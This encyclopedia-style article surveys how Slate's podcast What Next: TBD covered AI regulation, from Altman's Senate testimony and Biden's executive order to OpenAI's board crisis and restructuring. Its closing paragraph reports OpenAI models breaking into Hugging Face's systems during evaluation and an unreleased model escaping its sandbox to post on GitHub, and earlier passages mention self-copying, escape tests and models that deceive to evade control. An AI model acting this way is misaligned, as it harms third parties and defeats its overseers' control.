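# AI regulation on Lizzie O'Leary's podcast What Next: TBD

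## The programme and its approach to AI policy

*What Next: TBD* (TBD for short) is a podcast about technology and political power from Slate, an American online magazine. The journalist Lizzie O'Leary hosts it. TBD is the technology edition of *What Next*, Slate's daily news podcast, and comes out on Fridays and Sundays. By mid-April 2026, its directory entry showed 896 episodes.

The show began regularly covering attempts to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then TBD has covered promises that AI companies made at the White House, a presidential order, a California safety bill and a bill in Congress on AI-generated pornography. These episodes are a small part of its output. The same feed carries interviews about cryptocurrency, TikTok, Tesla, weight-loss drugs and bird flu, and many of its AI episodes are about jobs,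 scams or particular companies' fortunes rather than law.

### A scripted opening and one interview

In most episodes, O'Leary reads a scripted opening that recounts the news and explains why it matters, then interviews a guest, usually a reporter who covers the subject for another publication. Guest hosts sometimes take her place, as Emily Peck and Mary C. Curtis did in 2023.

The December 2023 episode "A Moral War for A.I.", which has a transcript on the podcast directory Podchaser, is a good example of the opening. O'Leary recounts how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, regained control of the company after its board had fired him. She then offers her own view that self-regulation, the idea that AI companies can police themselves, "seems almost painfully naive" when so much money is at stake. She gives her name and the show's only after that, about five minutes into the recording. Her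 guest, the journalist Karen Hao, spends the interview describing two camps within the AI industry.

This format suits fast-moving news. Slate released its episode on President Biden's executive order on AI four days after Biden signed it, and its episode on the White House promises a week after the companies made them. A reporter who has followed a bill for months can explain in half an hour who wants it, who is fighting it and what has to happen next, even to a listener who has never read a bill.

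The format also has drawbacks. With one guest, only the host can challenge that guest's account. Half an hour is too short to go through a long bill clause by clause. Because each episode is tied to that week's news, a listener who hears about a proposal may never learn from the show what became of it.

The seven policy episodes listed below had nine guest appearances, six of them by journalists. The other three guests were a critic of the industry, a member of Congress and an actress whose likeness had appeared in AI-generated pornography. None of the guests represented an AI company or a regulator. However, the programme has interviewed senior officials on other subjects, including Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who discussed a children's online safety bill.

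### The episodes on AI law and policy

The fullest public list of episodes of Slate's *What Next* technology edition covers all of 2023 and 2024 and ends on 1 June 2025. The table shows the episodes from that list that deal mainly with how governments, or the AI companies themselves, should control AI, and one on AI and elections, a subject regulators acted on soon afterwards. The last column paraphrases the question in Slate's description of each episode.

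| Date | Title | Guest | Question in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2023 | Who's Afraid of A.I.? | Meredith Whittaker, Signal Foundation | None. Slate states that AI already runs on surveillance data and serves large corporations |
| 28 July 2023 | Washington vs. A.I. | Makena Kelly, The Verge; Representative Don Beyer | Can the government keep up with the technology? |
| 3 November 2023 | Biden Goes After AI | Cecilia Kang, New York Times | Does the executive order go far enough? |
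| 1 December 2023 | A Moral War for A.I. | Karen Hao, The Atlantic | How far is OpenAI's leadership of the AI push a cause for concern? |
| 26 January 2024 | Are You Ready for the A.I. Election? | Makena Kelly, Wired | How can voters tell what is real? |
| 25 August 2024 | Who's Going to Regulate AI? | Rachael Myrow, KQED | Why do national politicians side with AI companies against California's safety bill? |
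| 18 May 2025 | You've Been Deepfaked | Joanne Chew, actress; Samantha Cole, 404 Media | What can people do when someone turns their likeness into AI-generated pornography? |

Several other episodes come close to the subject by discussing law in the context of a particular industry or dispute. In March 2023 Peck interviewed a health reporter about insurers that use software to decide how much care elderly patients receive. In October 2023 the show discussed the driverless-car company Cruise, which had taken its vehicles off the road two months after California regulators let it expand. A January 2024 episode covered the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI.

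Two subjects that a reader might expect had no episode of their own: Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. No title or description in the list mentions either, though either may have come up in passing in an interview. Altman testified on a Tuesday, and that week's Friday and Sunday episodes were about sports betting and tipping. The episode closest to the subject of the AI Act was an interview on 27 September 2024 with Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner who led the bloc's action against large technology companies, but Slate's description concerns her record on "Big Tech" in general.

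The table is incomplete after June 2025. At two episodes a week, the show will have released roughly 150 more by December 2026. Shorter listings from around New Year 2026 and from April 2026 cover fourteen of them. None of the fourteen is about AI law, although one is about users of the social network X who had its chatbot, Grok, make fake nude images of people.

The listings give titles, guests, running times and a few sentences of description, but not the full text of any interview in the table. The transcript of "A Moral War for A.I." includes O'Leary's opening. The descriptions reliably show what Slate thought an episode was about, but they are weak evidence of what a guest argued.

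### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary commitments

The measures discussed in these episodes differ in legal force, which listeners can easily forget when each one is covered as that week's news.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. For a federal statute, both houses of Congress must approve the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A statute can place new duties on private companies, set penalties for ignoring them and give an agency the power to enforce them. It stays in force until the legislature repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down. States make statutes in much the same way, with the governor in the president's place. California's SB 1047, the subject of the August 2024 episode, did not become a statute because the governor vetoed it.

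An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can act quickly. However, it can only direct agencies to use powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides, and a later president can revoke it with a signature.

"Washington vs. A.I." covered the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, along with a "legislative framework" from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The companies faced no legal penalty for breaking their commitments, and Schumer's framework was a nonbinding plan for future statutes.

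Agencies can also apply old statutes to new technology. The January 2024 episode followed a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. Two weeks after the episode, without needing a new statute or an executive order, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on artificial voices in phone calls covers voices made with AI.

### "Who's Afraid of A.I.?"

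The first episode in the table is about what regulation should be for. Its guest, Meredith Whittaker, is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. According to Fast Company, Google pushed her out of her job there in 2019, partly because she had organised employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones.

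Two warnings about AI were in the news when the episode came out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google so he could speak about the danger that AI might surpass and destroy humanity. Some weeks earlier, an open letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. In its description of the episode, Slate covers surveillance data, algorithmic bias and the corporations that own the systems, but mentions neither warning. It places the real fight in the Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which had begun that month, and dismisses the idea of a war with Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

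The writers' strike was a natural example for the show, which had covered it a week earlier. Among other things, the writers wanted to limit AI before studios came to rely on it. They won some limits in September 2023, in a contract that restricts how studios may use AI in writing scripts. They obtained these enforceable rules by bargaining with their employers while Congress was still discussing AI.

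TBD repeated its interview with Whittaker on 31 December 2023, according to the year-end list for the technology edition of Slate's *What Next*. On the page for the repeat, Slate's *Who's Afraid of A.I.?* (2023), the producers present it as one of the year's "biggest, strangest, and best stories". The other two repeats that season were about pedestrian deaths and Twitter's blue checks. By then the show had also covered the White House promises, Biden's order and the crisis at OpenAI, but the producers chose to repeat the Whittaker interview instead.

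Whittaker made her case in several places that spring and summer. Slate published an interview with her, "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of", which may be an edited version of the podcast conversation. A post on Doug Belshaw's website, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes it at length.

She begins by describing AI systems as statistical tools that make predictions from large amounts of data, which companies gathered by tracking people. She says the data is often "flimsy", yet companies present the results as intelligent and sell them as fit to make important decisions. Thought Shrapnel's *AI = surveillance* quotes an example she gave to the news site TechCrunch. A camera with emotion recognition, a technique she calls pseudo-scientific, labels a passer-by as happy, sad or a liar. Employers, governments and border agencies can buy such systems, and the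 label may affect what that person is allowed to do, whether or not it is right.

A handful of corporations have power because they hold detailed files on billions of people and supply the computing that other institutions depend on, with almost no accountability. Whittaker does not think this is inevitable. "We know who the actors are, we know where they live," she told Slate.

Her objection to talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, follows from the first two steps. She argues that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others, are already at risk from these systems. Treating AI as an emergency only when it threatens everyone means discounting harm to everyone else until the most privileged people are threatened too. She called this "another way of sitting on our hands while these harms play out."

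People who take existential risk seriously have an answer to this, although they did not give it in direct reply to her. On 30 May 2023, less than three weeks after the episode, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin explains, they kept it to 22 words because they did not all agree on what the threat looks like or how to stop it. Supporting the statement does not require neglecting present harms, and extinction would kill the low-wage workers in Whittaker's list as well as the executives.

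The argument for this fear does not depend on the quality of the data in 2023. The magazine Arc summarises the version put forward by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably be fatal. They expect machines to become better and faster than people at most work that matters economically and strategically. Because a system's abilities and values are independent, greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine care about people, and it would probably have little use for them. One can reject this argument by denying that AI will become so capable, or by holding that developers will find a way to give it suitable values. Whittaker's description of flawed statistical systems supports the first objection only if the systems stay as they were, and they have become far more capable since she gave it.

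Whittaker's argument gives a reason to ask who benefits when the debate turns to future machines, though it does not show that extinction is unlikely. The statement's brevity helps her case, since executives could sign it without accepting any new duties. The columnist David Meyer, who heard her speak in Berlin that June, treated both her position and the warnings of extinction as extremes in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that* (2023). Yet the two sides can want some of the same rules. For example, a legal duty to let outsiders test a system before its release could help to catch both a biased hiring tool and a model with more dramatic dangers.

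They differ more over who should shape those rules. Whittaker feared that the industry was gaining too much influence over regulation. In Context's *President of Signal Foundation calls for ‘meaningful’ AI regulation*, from June 2023, she said that any worthwhile rules would come from pressure "by the people who are most at risk of harm". She expected little from Congress. According to the *Transcript* of the Futurist Summit, when an interviewer asked whether she was optimistic about lawmakers, she replied that they had failed to pass a federal privacy law in more than twenty years. She also pointed to the billions of dollars she said technology companies were spending on lobbying.

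## Congress in 2023: Sam Altman's testimony and "Washington vs. A.I."

On 16 May 2023, four days after TBD released its interview with Whittaker, a Senate subcommittee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. The witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for challenging AI companies' claims.

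According to the *Transcript*, the hearing began with an AI imitation of its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal. "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation," the voice said. ChatGPT had written the remarks, and software trained on Blumenthal's speeches had produced the voice. Blumenthal then made much the same argument himself, saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real.

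Senator Dick Durbin was less sure that Congress could regulate A.I. He said that the founders designed the Senate to slow things down and that its record on fast-changing technology was humbling. He also could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". That day's news coverage focused on the request for regulation. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, led with Altman's statement that government intervention would be critical.

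### What the three witnesses proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The government would also set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

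The licence would have covered few companies. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need one, Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to decide by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare researchers, start-ups and open-source projects. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, rather than the models of 2023, so the strict rules OpenAI was asking for might not have applied to anything it sold at the time.

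His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also a little softer than his answer to Kennedy. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models, together with incentives to comply. Registration is the weaker requirement because a company only has to tell the government about a model, rather than wait for permission as it would with a licence.

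Marcus wanted a safety review before any product was released to a very large number of people, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. A company would have to show outside scientists that the benefits of its system outweighed the harms. A second body would monitor products after release and could recall them, and the government would pay for more research on AI safety. He thought this would require a cabinet-level organisation in the United States and, eventually, an international agency.

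Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, assess the likely effects, including bias. In answer to Senator Lindsey Graham, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, since existing regulators had authority in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need.

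There are good reasons to regulate uses. A law against discrimination in lending already applies whether a person or a program turns down the loan, and an agency that knows lending can enforce it. But Hirono pointed out that someone can ask the same AI system for a joke or for material that amounts to election fraud, so it is hard to sort systems by use in advance. Rules on use would also do little about the dangers on Altman's list. If a model can escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon, people need to know that before anyone uses it.

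The hearing was friendly, and some critics thought it was too friendly. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, linked its "chummy" tone to a private dinner Altman had held with lawmakers. She also said technology executives were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, and she objected to that idea. Lawmakers who believe it are likely to leave the decisions to the industry.

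TBD gave the hearing no episode of its own, and its next one on AI policy, ten weeks later, was about newer events.

### "Washington vs. A.I."

O'Leary opens *Washington vs. A.I.* with Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was then 73 and studying for a master's degree in AI. Her other guest was Makena Kelly, who covered politics for The Verge. On the episode's page, Slate asks whether the government can keep up with the technology, and in a shorter listing it asks whether officials have learned from earlier efforts to oversee the industry. Neither description gives the guests' answers.

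Beyer is a good example for the first question because he was making an unusual effort to keep up and was still years from finishing his degree. According to ARLnow's *From the classroom to the Capitol, Rep. Beyer helps lead charge*, an interview from early 2024, he had completed nearly six of nine prerequisite courses, including multivariable calculus and Python programming. He took one class a semester at George Mason University, expected to need about four more years, and hoped to graduate before he turned 80. In January 2026, George Mason's *The Future of Fusion Energy and AI with the Hon. Don Beyer* introduced him, at 75, as a computer science student there.

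Still, members of Congress can regulate a technology without being able to build it. Their laws on aircraft and medicines set goals and give an agency of specialists the power to fill in the details. Whether Congress can keep up with AI depends at least as much on whether enough members will vote for a similar arrangement as on their technical expertise.

### The voluntary commitments and Schumer's framework

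The episode's news was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Slate names Meta, Google and OpenAI; the others were Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection and Microsoft. They agreed to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with each other. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their systems could and could not do.

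Blumenthal had invited commitments like these in May, when he said the industry did not have to wait for Congress. They resembled Altman's proposals, especially on testing, but left out a licensing agency with the power to revoke licences. The companies could choose their own testers and decide whether they had done enough. The closest thing to enforcement was the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and might have argued that a company misled consumers by advertising a safety promise it did not keep.

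Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The value of the promises depended partly on how soon Congress replaced them.

Schumer had announced his plan for doing so a month earlier. His "SAFE Innovation" framework named five aims: security, accountability, protecting the foundations of democracy, explainability (being able to tell why a system gave a particular answer) and innovation. He proposed to begin by having executives, researchers and civil-society groups educate senators in a series of closed forums, rather than by drafting a bill, and he held the forums that autumn.

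The forums led to another plan, a roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published in May 2024. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the rules to Senate committees. On a Lawfare podcast, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, praised the cooperation behind the roadmap but thought it might pay too little attention to the side effects of developing and deploying more AI. He added that existing agencies lack the staff, structure and culture to keep up with new technology. A year after the first hearing, the Senate's leaders had learned a good deal about AI but had not settled on a law.

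### Altman's change of position

Altman next testified on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. The hearing was about how to beat China in AI, and the other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. The panel included no independent scientist, whereas the 2023 panel had included Marcus.

Undark (2025) opened a podcast with the best-known exchange. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed" process of prior government approval for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Cruz had phrased the question so that almost any executive would agree. But two years earlier, Altman had asked for a rule requiring developers to hold a licence before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval.

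Altman's other answers were similar. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and that safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023, was notably absent from his testimony. When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops measurement and technical standards, should set standards for AI, Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). He did agree with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, which put him closer to Montgomery's 2023 position than to his own from that year.

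He gave two reasons. The first was that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", so delay could be harmful. He gave the second when Senator Brian Shatz asked whether he would be content with no rules at all. Altman said some policy was good, since people want to trust a product without testing it themselves, as they do when they board a plane. But he said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far", though he gave no example of a rule that had done so.

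Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed along with the administration. The timing makes this plausible. In 2023, a licence for future systems would have been little burden to OpenAI. By 2025, its models were closer to the abilities Altman had named as thresholds, so the same licence would probably have applied to products it was preparing to sell. But someone could also sincerely fear both unsafe AI and clumsy regulation, and come to fear the regulation more. We can't tell from the testimony alone which explanation is right. Either way, senators who favoured licensing in 2023 had lost their most prominent supporter in the industry.

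### Beyer's view and the record of Congress

Beyer had never shared Altman's enthusiasm for licensing. "We can't regulate the math or the computer science," he told ARLnow in early 2024. He said lawmakers were instead regulating "end uses". If an AI system was biased or invaded someone's privacy, the law should call this unacceptable and set out the consequences. Like Montgomery's similar approach, this does not address models that are dangerous before anyone uses them. But Beyer did not apply the rule strictly. He co-sponsored the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which was meant to reveal more about the data behind large models, whatever their uses.

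He was also wary of a new agency. In FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*, another interview from early 2024, he said that NASA, the Defense Department and the Fish and Wildlife Service would need very different kinds of oversight. He preferred to let 20 or 30 agencies try and to learn from the ones that failed. His bill would have required federal agencies to follow NIST's guidelines for managing AI risks. President Biden's executive order already took steps toward this, but Beyer wanted a statute because the next president could reverse the order. He said NIST had only two and a half people assigned to the guidelines.

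Beyer was hopeful at that point. He wanted Biden to sign three to five AI bills in 2024, and he expected an "extraordinary contrast" with Congress's record on social media, on which he said it had done virtually nothing for 24 years.

By May 2026 he no longer drew that contrast. In that month's Practical AI podcast episode, *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (2026), he said that Congress had "basically done just one bill" on AI, the Take It Down Act. By his count, a bipartisan House task force he served on had made 80 legislative recommendations, and Congress had acted on one. He still wanted a national framework, and also an agreement with China and Europe modeled on the Geneva Conventions. Until Congress produced a framework, he said, it should not stop the states from doing their best. He blamed the delay partly on the parties' familiar disagreement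 over regulation and partly on the administration, which had not pressed for federal rules.

The Take It Down Act, which Cruz sponsored and President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The House passed the act 409 to 2. Congress can evidently act on AI when the harm is easy to understand and hardly anyone will defend it. But the act does not require developers to test a model, disclose how it works or get permission to release it, which were the subjects of the 2023 hearing.

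Beyer's count is a fair one of laws that restrict what private companies and individuals do with AI. It leaves out the AI provisions in the annual defence bills, but those mostly concern the military's own use of AI. Congress has not written national rules, and Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes that it has also declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

New proposals kept appearing in 2026. Podcasters discussed *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. In July, Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* described lawmakers' interest in a way to shut down AI systems, after what the newsletter called a cyberattack by OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI safety statute, created a licensing agency or turned the voluntary commitments into law.

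Some members of Congress were still asking basic questions in 2026. At a private meeting that year where House members aired their worries about AI, Representative William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use a person's likeness to create pornographic images, according to an account on Rep. Min's website. The Take It Down Act had made it a crime to publish such images, but not to create them.

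That spring, TBD interviewed Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania about AI in policing and immigration enforcement. Slate wrote in the episode description that the industry was spending millions to remain unregulated and that Lee wanted "guardrails", a word Montgomery had used before the Senate three years earlier.

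## Biden's executive order, OpenAI's board and the EU AI Act

Between 30 October and 8 December 2023, three ways of controlling AI were in the news. President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, as its rules allowed, but he was back within a week. European Union negotiators then agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, a law backed by fines. TBD devoted one episode to the order, two to the OpenAI crisis and none to the AI Act.

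### "Biden Goes After AI"

The episode of 3 November 2023 opens with the story of Biden watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. O'Leary's guest, Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, says the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, rather than the film, led to his executive order.

Kang is surely right about the film. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) builds on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for managing AI risks, both of which the government published before the film came out. The Blueprint also predates ChatGPT, so the chatbot explains the order's urgency better than its origins.

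Most of the order consisted of tasks for federal agencies, such as writing guidelines for testing models and labelling AI-generated content. Only a short part placed duties directly on AI developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. Examples included a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to create biological or nuclear weapons, and one that evades human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

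Developers of these models had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

A model's abilities are hard to predict, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

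Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days, though real clusters run well below full speed. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule mainly concerned future models.

Biden made the reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. This was an unusual use of the law.

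### Did the order go far enough?

The order went further than July's voluntary commitments because it required companies to tell officials what they were building. It did much less to control what companies did next, since a developer could report an alarming test result and still release the model. Until NIST published its testing guidance, a company only had to hand over the results of tests it had chosen to run.

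The order also did little about businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution think tank, made a similar point in *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence*, a Brookings podcast released the same day as TBD's episode. She said federal agencies were not the main worry. Like Beyer, she wanted Congress to back the order with legislation, and she warned that a new president could otherwise weaken it.

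In Biden's defence, only Congress could have created a licensing agency or new fines, and it had not done so. Some critics thought he had already stretched the Defense Production Act too far. The order probably did about as much as a president could do alone, but that was not enough to govern the industry.

Turner Lee's warning came true less than fifteen months later. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finished it.

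Some of the work survived, but it depended on companies' consent. Companies could still choose to follow NIST's guidance. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in the same week as the order, continues within NIST as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every leading developer or make the results public.

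Trump signed his own order on advanced models in June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities instead of a computing threshold. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

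This leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Yet the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even without a licensing system, the government can evidently stop a model, but developers have no published standard they can use to predict when it will.

### "A Moral War for A.I."

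OpenAI's crisis began two weeks after the Biden episode. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and by the night of 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take him back. TBD had released "Inside OpenAI's Implosion", with the reporter Mike Isaac, that day. Slate dates a fuller episode, "A Moral War for A.I." with Karen Hao, to 1 December.

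In the machine-made transcript on Podchaser, O'Leary describes a contradiction in OpenAI's founding. The company began as a nonprofit meant to help humanity, but it also had a profit-making wing, which had attracted $13 billion from Microsoft. By then Altman had won and the original board had gone. She thought this made the idea of self-regulation look naive.

Hao agrees about self-regulation but defends the board. The directors had the right to fire a chief executive who they thought was leading OpenAI away from its mission, and Altman had helped design that arrangement. She accepts criticism of how they fired him, but says that in doing so the board did "exactly what it was set up to do". Later she describes OpenAI's structure as an experiment in the best possible form of self-regulation, and its collapse as a damning sign.

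Even if OpenAI's board did its job, it may still have shown that self-regulation doesn't work. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company could not run without its staff and Microsoft's money and computers, and both the staff and Microsoft sided with him. A government regulator is in a stronger position because a company's employees cannot bring the regulator down by threatening to resign.

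The collapse is weaker evidence against self-regulation if the directors handled Altman's removal badly. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained its decision.

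In 2023, O'Leary and Hao discussed the crisis partly as a clash between people optimistic about AI and people who feared it, but Hao cautioned that only a handful of people knew the real reasons for Altman's firing. WilmerHale blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the board rather than a dispute about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, testified in 2026 that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause, Newsday reported.

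O'Leary also asked whether Altman now had more power. Hao guessed that he did, even though he had given up his board seat (he got it back in March 2024). She thought he was unlikely to have accepted new directors he did not expect to win over, but admitted she had thought the previous board was on his side too. When O'Leary asked whether it troubled her that all the new directors were men, Hao said including just one woman might have given a false sense of representation. Her main worry was that only three people held so much power.

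### OpenAI's board since 2023

In 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

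Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

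State officials negotiated these terms and still oversee them, so OpenAI no longer regulates itself quite as Hao described. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed the requirement to put the mission first on safety issues.

But the Foundation and the company still have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from autumn 2026, counts 11 Foundation directors, only two of whom are not on the company's board. The second is Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. He also advises the government at CAISI, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will now stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government loses some of his help as OpenAI gains independent oversight.

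When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake, because a special class of share lets it control the board even if it sells all its ordinary shares (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). The stake still gives the nonprofit a strong interest in the company's success. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

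By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and moving towards a public share sale, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That month a jury found that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had waited too long to sue over its change of direction, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict did not settle whether Altman and his colleagues had betrayed the charity's founding purpose, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

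The safety committee's formal power to halt a release is stronger than anything in the voluntary commitments, but the directors also had clear legal power in 2023. The committee's power will be tested most if it wants to stop a model that investors are counting on.

### Two kinds of risk, and software without a body

The "moral war" is also about which dangers of AI deserve attention, and O'Leary asks Hao to explain them to someone outside Silicon Valley. Hao begins with existential risk. People take years to get an education, and when they share what they know, they misunderstand each other and disagree. A digital system could learn from data in a few months and then instantly pass on everything it had learned. If such systems are intelligent, someone might quickly build one that could outsmart and manipulate people, and destroy them if they got in the way of its survival.

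Hao calls this scenario extremely hypothetical. She says scientists do not agree on what intelligence is, so it is unclear whether anyone has created it in a machine. She also doubts whether a digital system could act in the physical world, since people are dangerous partly because they have bodies.

She contrasts this fear with concern about harm AI has already done. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians, facial recognition has contributed to the wrongful arrest of Black men, and hiring software has rejected women. People who focus on these cases, including Whittaker, think fixing today's problems would also lead to better AI later. Those who worry about existential risk reply that any attempt to look further ahead will be hypothetical.

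Later events have weakened Hao's doubt about bodies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The day before that disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its closed-off testing environment (sandbox) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

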